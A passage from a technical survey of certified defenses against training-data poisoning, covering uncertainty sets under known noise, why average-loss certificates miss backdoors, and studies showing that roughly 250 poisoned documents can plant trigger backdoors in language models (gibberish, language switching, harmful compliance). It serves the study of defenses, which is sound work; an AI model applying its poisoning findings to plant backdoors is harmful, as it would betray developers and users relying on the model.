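$$\mathcal U=\big\{Q:\ \mathrm{TV}\big(T(Q),\hat P_n\big)\le r\big\},\qquad r=\sqrt{\frac{\max\{k,\,2\ln(2/\delta)\}}{n}} .$$

The data are a sample from $T(P)$, so the observed empirical distribution is within $r$ of $T(P)$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, and in that case $P$ belongs to the set. The radius covers only sampling error and has no term for corruption. For a million survey answers and 95 percent confidence, $r$ is 0.0027. The noise halves the distance between any two candidates, so the set contains shares within $2r$ of 0.30, from about 0.295 to 0.305.

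The set shrinks to $P$ because each clean distribution leads to only one noisy distribution, and different clean distributions lead to different noisy ones. A poisoner can turn one clean distribution into many observed ones, so several clean distributions can remain consistent with the data however much of it arrives. Known noise can also keep the set from shrinking. If respondents answer falsely half the time, for example, every $p$ leads to 50 percent yes answers. Farokhi rules this out in the proof by requiring the probability that a value stays unchanged to exceed $k$ times the largest probability that it becomes any particular other value.

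The condition is stricter than necessary in his experiment, which predicts interest rates from about 2.26 million loans after adding privacy noise. It holds only if the privacy budget, which is larger when less noise is added, exceeds about 64. With budgets of 3 and 10, the robust regression still approached the performance of a regression on the original data as the sample grew. With budgets of 30 and 100, the noise was so weak that ignoring it did almost no harm.

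For continuous data, Hsieh and Gan (2025), in *Is Noisy Data a Blessing in Disguise?*, replace TV with Wasserstein distance. The radius then shrinks at the usual slow rate, of order $n^{-1/d}$ when the dimension $d$ is greater than two. They prove that the set shrinks to $P$ if the noise is independent of the data and has a characteristic function (a kind of Fourier transform) that is almost never zero. The characteristic function of the noisy data is the product of those of the clean data and the noise, so zeros in the noise's function would erase part of the information about $P$. Hsieh and Gan don't show how fast the set shrinks to $P$, and removing normal noise from continuous data is known to be slow.

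The "blessing" in the title is an advantage over ignoring the noise, not over having clean data. Hsieh and Gan show that, at the same radius, accounting for mean-zero noise never worsens the worst case if the utility is concave, which corresponds to a convex loss. Such noise can only raise the average of a convex loss, so noisy data make a model look worse than it is.

Their convex program for computing the worst case is also unreliable. If the two observations are −1 and 1, and the noise adds −1 or 1 with equal probability, a clean distribution with all its mass at 0 reproduces the data exactly, so its distance should be zero. The program averages over the noise separately for each observation, so it assigns this distribution a distance of 1. It can therefore leave out distributions that belong to the set, and the resulting bound may be too optimistic.

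All of this depends on knowing the noise distribution. Organizations that add noise for privacy often publish it, and instrument makers list it in data sheets. If the published figure is wrong, coverage can fail without warning, just as it can with a bad guess of $\alpha$. Suppose the published probability of a false answer in the survey is 0.25, but the actual probability is 0.20 and the true share is 0.30. Then 38 percent of the answers are yes, and the learner infers a share of 0.26. With a million answers the margin is only 0.005, so the set misses the clean distribution, and collecting more answers shrinks the margin further.

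## What the certificate does not protect

A certificate bounds the average loss over the clean distribution, so it gives little protection on inputs that are rare under that distribution. An attacker can therefore plant a backdoor, a harmful behavior that appears only when an input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd string of characters.

### A backdoor within a tight bound

Suppose a company trains a spam filter on a million messages, of which an attacker planted 250. Each planted message is spam, contains the trigger and is labeled "not spam". Only one clean message in a billion contains the trigger. Both filters in the table misclassify 50,000 of the clean training messages. The first lets through every message with the trigger, while the second ignores the trigger and recognizes all 250 planted messages as spam.

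| | Filter with the backdoor | Filter without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disagreements with the training labels | 50,000 | 50,250 |
| Certificate for replacement, before sampling error | 5.025% | 5.050% |
| Error under the clean distribution | about 5% | about 5% |
| Error on spam with the trigger | 100% | same as on other spam |

Both certificates are valid and tight. The backdoor can raise the clean error by at most one in a billion, so no bound on the average error could reveal it. Worst-case training picks the filter with the backdoor, because that filter fits the planted labels and so has the lower training error. A graded loss doesn't solve the problem, since reweighting puts more weight on the points a model fits worst, and for a filter without the backdoor these include the planted messages.

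The same limit applies to any rare group of inputs. If a group has probability $p$ under the clean distribution and the certificate is $c$, the group contributes at least $p$ times its own average loss to the total, so

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\ell\mid\text{group}]\ \le\ \frac cp .$$

If a certificate bounds the overall error rate at 5 percent, the error rate in a group that makes up a fifth of the data is at most 25 percent. For a group that makes up 5 percent or less, the bound is at least 100 percent, so it guarantees nothing. Patients with a rare disease can be such a group, which leaves them unprotected even when no attacker has corrupted the data.

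To bound the loss on triggered inputs, the learner would need an uncertainty set containing a distribution in which every input has the trigger. That distribution's TV distance from the clean distribution is almost 1, so a TV set large enough to include it would contain nearly every distribution. If the trigger changes an input by at most a small distance $\varepsilon$, like a faint pattern on a photograph, the learner can instead certify the inflated loss, which is the highest loss within $\varepsilon$ of each input. This bounds the average loss even if the attacker adds the trigger to every test input.

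### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many documents an attacker needs to plant a backdoor in a large language model. Earlier researchers had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1 percent, which is an enormous amount of text for a large model.

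The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained every size on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, and the two smaller sizes also on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text and ran every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

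The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers compared the perplexity of text generated with and without the trigger, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. Perplexity measures how hard text is to predict, and a value of 50 is equivalent to guessing among 50 equally likely tokens. No attack succeeded with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 or 500 the increase exceeded 200 at every model size. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 percent for the largest.

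In a second set of experiments, the researchers resumed the training of an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and trained it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1 to 5 percent, and success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples used in training. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. They also fine-tuned two finished models (trained them further on a smaller dataset) so that a trigger would make them comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples required, and the models still behaved normally without the trigger.

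Souly and colleagues didn't test whether backdoors planted during initial training survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. They also note that more complex behaviors may require more poisoned data.

Later experiments support both the importance of the count and this reservation. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) found across 161 fine-tuning runs that whether a backdoor took hold depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share, but at least 750 were needed. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a more complex behavior during initial training. Success fell sharply at low poisoning rates, to 1.4 percent of test prompts with 2,500 documents in a single run. This result shows that a few hundred documents aren't enough for every backdoor. It doesn't show that the share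 matters, because the size of the training text was constant and the number and share of poisoned documents fell together.

### Why the certificate can tighten while the backdoor persists

If the number $m$ of poisoned points is fixed, the corruption rate $\alpha=m/n$ falls as the number $n$ of training points grows, and the certificate tightens. In the study by Souly and colleagues, the poisoned share of the training data was about 22 times smaller for the largest model than for the smallest, yet the backdoor worked equally well. Both findings can hold because the certificate covers performance on clean inputs, while the backdoor acts on inputs that contain its trigger.

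A simple model that predicts the most common label in each category shows how this can happen. Suppose messages with the trigger form their own category, and the training data contain 250 poisoned messages in it and no clean ones. The poisoned labels then determine the prediction there, however many messages the other categories hold. The corruption rate is $250/n$ across all $n$ training messages but 100 percent within the category. The certificate depends on the overall rate, and the category has almost no weight in the clean average.

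More clean data would help only if it contained the trigger. To outnumber the poisoned messages, the learner would need 251 clean messages with the trigger. If one clean message in a billion contains it, the learner would have to collect about 251 billion clean messages.

Neural networks don't keep separate categories, so this explains only part of the result. In particular, it doesn't explain why 100 documents were too few. Souly and colleagues suggest that a network needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data before it learns the behavior.

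Average performance on clean data, by contrast, does depend on the poisoned share. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of language models that differed only in whether the training text contained poison, and compared their perplexity on clean text. The relative increase was roughly

$$\Delta\approx C\alpha^a,$$

where $C$ and $a$ depended on the size of the model and the length of training. If this relation continues to hold at very low rates, the average harm from 250 documents vanishes as the training text grows. Their poisoned shares were larger than those in backdoor studies, however, and they didn't measure whether any backdoor worked.

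Halder and colleagues also show that $a$ would normally be 2 if the loss changed smoothly. A small poisoned share $\alpha$ then moves the best parameters by an amount proportional to $\alpha$. The clean loss is flat at its minimum, so it rises only in proportion to $\alpha^2$. Reducing the corruption rate by a factor of 22 would therefore reduce the harm by a factor of almost 500. The exponents in their experiments weren't whole numbers, which they attribute to rare but influential examples in the data.

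Standard tests of a model's abilities miss the same failures that the certificate misses. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models scored on average within one percentage point of the unpoisoned ones on general benchmarks.

### Other guarantees against poisoning

Other certified defenses make different assumptions, and some of them cover triggered inputs.

| Method | What it holds fixed | What it bounds |
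| --- | --- | --- |
| Training on the worst case | the corruption rate | average loss over the clean distribution |
| Outlier removal with an attack bound | the clean training data and the filter | average test loss after any attack, approximately |
| Parameter bounds | the training algorithm, starting values and order of the data | every parameter of the trained model |
| Exact search for the worst attack | the same, plus a list of test points | highest error on those test points |
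| Voting over partitions | the rule that splits the data | number of poisoned points that cannot change a given prediction |
| Randomized smoothing | the random changes to the data | number and size of changes that cannot alter a given prediction |

#### The loss an attack can cause

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, study a learner who first discards every point outside some region $F$ and then minimizes a convex loss on the rest. An attacker adds $\alpha n$ points to $n$ clean ones. Their bound takes three steps:

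1. If the sample is large enough, the test loss is close to the average loss on the clean training points.
2. Losses are never negative, so adding the losses on the poisoned points can only increase the total.
3. Training minimizes this total, so the trained model's total is no higher than that of any other model $\theta$. For a given $\theta$, the worst attack puts every poisoned point where the loss is highest within $F$.

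The worst possible test loss is therefore at most about

$$\min_\theta\Big\{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell(\theta,z_i)+\alpha\max_{z\in F}\ell(\theta,z)\Big\}.$$

The last term has the same form as $\alpha\,\ell_{\max}$ in the certificate for replacement, but the filter reduces the largest loss. For example, if $\alpha$ is 3 percent and a model has an average clean loss of 0.05, a filter that reduces its largest loss from 50 to 2 lowers its bound from 1.55 to 0.11. The third step also assumes that the filter removes few important clean points.

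Computing the bound requires a sum over clean data, so a developer with a clean dataset can use it to test a defense in advance, but a learner who has only poisoned data can't. The bound also applies only to the average loss, so it doesn't rule out a backdoor.

The strength of the defense depends on the data and on how the learner chooses the filter. Steinhardt and colleagues first gave the filter the true center of each class. On images of the digits 1 and 7 and on photographs of dogs and fish, none of the attacks they tried raised the test error above 4 percent, even with poison equal to 30 percent of the clean data. Film reviews were much easier to attack because their many irrelevant words left room for harmful points within the filter's limits. When the learner had to estimate the centers from poisoned data, attackers could shift the filter and do more damage on the images.

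#### Bounds on the trained model

*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) bounds the parameters that training can produce. At each update, it computes a range for each parameter that contains the parameter's value under all the changes the attacker could have made. The final ranges contain every model the attacker could cause the learner to train, so the learner can use them to bound predictions on any input, including one with a trigger.

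These ranges can grow quickly. Suppose each update averages the gradients of 100 points, one of them poisoned, and every gradient lies between −1 and 1. Changing the poisoned point can move the average by up to 0.02. With a step size of 0.1, each update widens a parameter's range by 0.002 in each direction, or by 2 after a thousand updates. The clean gradients also depend on the uncertain parameters, which can widen the ranges further. The resulting guarantee is valid, but it may cover models that no attack could produce.

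Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, avoid this looseness by writing the attack, every training update and the final test as a single optimization problem. Any solution the solver finds is an actual attack, and the solver also computes an upper limit on what any attack could achieve. An attack that reaches this limit is provably the worst one.

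This precision requires a lot of computation. Their experiments use linear models trained on 80 to 320 points, with a limit of one hour and eight processor threads per problem. On a dataset of 100 points, the solver found the provably worst attack only when the attacker could change fewer than six labels. There are about 75 million ways to choose five labels out of 100. For larger attacks, the solver still gave a valid upper limit. The looser methods that bound each update separately guaranteed no accuracy at all in these experiments.

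Both approaches certify a single training run with fixed starting values and a fixed data order. A different random seed requires a new calculation.

#### Voting

Deep partition aggregation, the voting method in the experiments of Bennouna and colleagues, protects single predictions against poisoned training points. A fixed rule assigns each training point to one of many groups based only on that point's content. The learner trains one model per group, and the models vote on each prediction. Adding a point changes only one group, so it can change at most one vote.

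Suppose 1,000 models vote on an input, with 760 choosing one class and 200 the runner-up. An attacker who inserted 250 training points could have affected at most 250 models. Even if all 250 had voted for the leading class and would have voted for the runner-up without the attack, the leading class would still have won 510 to 450, so the prediction would have been the same. Replacing a point can affect two models, one whose training data loses the old point and one whose training data gains the new one, so the same margin protects against 125 replacements.

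This guarantee depends on the number of poisoned points, regardless of the dataset's size, and it also holds for inputs with a trigger. But each model learns from only a small part of the data, so voting can do worse than ordinary training even on clean data, as it did in those experiments. A thousand language models, each trained on a thousandth of the available text, would probably be much weaker than one model trained on all of it.

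Differentially private training, which adds noise so that no single record has much influence, also gives a guarantee that depends on the number of poisoned records. The strictest form ensures that replacing one record changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most $e^\lambda$, so replacing $m$ records changes it by a factor of at most $e^{m\lambda}$. With $\lambda=0.001$ and $m=250$, this factor is about 1.28. If training on clean data has a 1 percent chance of producing a model that misclassifies a particular triggered input, replacing 250 records with poisoned ones can raise that chance to at most about 1.28 percent. A smaller $\lambda$ gives a stronger guarantee but requires more noise, which usually makes the model less accurate.

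### Divergence balls around randomized training sets

Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, also consider a ball of distributions, but each member is a distribution over whole training sets. Their method is a form of randomized smoothing, which averages predictions over random changes to the data. It has four steps:

1. Draw $k$ of the $n$ training points at random.
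2. Add random noise to them, and to the test input if it may contain a trigger.
3. Train a model on the noisy points and record its prediction.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and report the most common prediction.

The first two steps turn the received data $S$ into a distribution $M(S)$ over noisy training sets. The clean data $S'$ would have given another distribution, $M(S')$. Rose and Oprea compute a radius $\tau$ such that $M(S')$ lies in the ball around $M(S)$ for every clean dataset the attacker could have started from. They measure the distance with an $f$-divergence, which averages a convex function $f$ of the ratio between two distributions. TV, KL and chi-square are $f$-divergences.

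With a TV radius of $\tau$, the share of votes for any class can differ by at most $\tau$ between clean and received data. In the worst case the leading class loses $\tau$ and the runner-up gains $\tau$, so the prediction cannot change if the leader is ahead by more than $2\tau$.

Suppose the attacker has changed 600 of 60,000 training images, each by at most half the standard deviation of the noise, and each model trains on 100 images drawn with replacement. The number $s$ of poisoned images in a draw averages one. Rose and Oprea show that the radius is at most

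$$\tau=\sum_{s=0}^{100}\Pr[s]\,\Big(2\Phi\big(\tfrac{\varepsilon\sqrt s}{2\sigma}\big)-1\Big),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest change to an image, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi$ the standard normal distribution function. Here $\varepsilon/\sigma=0.5$ and $\tau$ is about 0.15, so a lead of 70 percent to 30 percent is safe. Without noise, a single poisoned image could completely change a model's prediction. The radius would then be the chance of drawing at least one, 0.63, and not even a unanimous vote would be safe. With noise but no random draws, all 600 changes would count at once and the radius would be almost 1.

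TV gives a simple condition but usually not the strongest one. Rose and Oprea therefore use a family called hockey-stick divergences, which can give the strongest certificate possible from the vote shares. They account for a trigger of size $\varepsilon_{\text{test}}$ on the test input by replacing $\varepsilon^2s$ in the calculation with $\varepsilon^2s+\varepsilon_{\text{test}}^2$.

They trained 10,000 models for handwritten digits and 1,000 for the small photographs of CIFAR-10. One task was to distinguish the digits 1 and 7, with limits on the changes to the training images and on the trigger at test time. With 2 percent of the training points poisoned, they could certify correct predictions for more than 45 percent of test images. An earlier method that adds noise to the full training set certified none once more than 0.5 percent of the points were poisoned. When the attacker can make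 large changes to each image, adding noise gives little more protection than random draws alone.

The certificate guarantees that the vote gives the same prediction it would have given with the clean training data, but that prediction may be wrong. If the clean sample is small or unrepresentative, most of the models may agree on the wrong answer, and the learner can still certify it.

For the same reason, the ball doesn't cover the clean distribution $P$. Its members are distributions over noisy training sets, whereas $P$ is a distribution over single data points. The radius depends on the learner's randomization and the changes the attacker may make. It doesn't account for the difference between $P$ and a sample from it, and the proof doesn't assume that the data were sampled from any distribution.

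A learner who wants an accuracy guarantee on $P$ also needs clean test data. If 45 percent of 1,000 clean, labeled test images have predictions that are both correct and certified, the learner can use Hoeffding's inequality to subtract about 4 percentage points for sampling error at 95 percent confidence. The learner can then expect correct predictions on at least 41 percent of new images from $P$, even if the attacker adds a trigger of the allowed size to each one.
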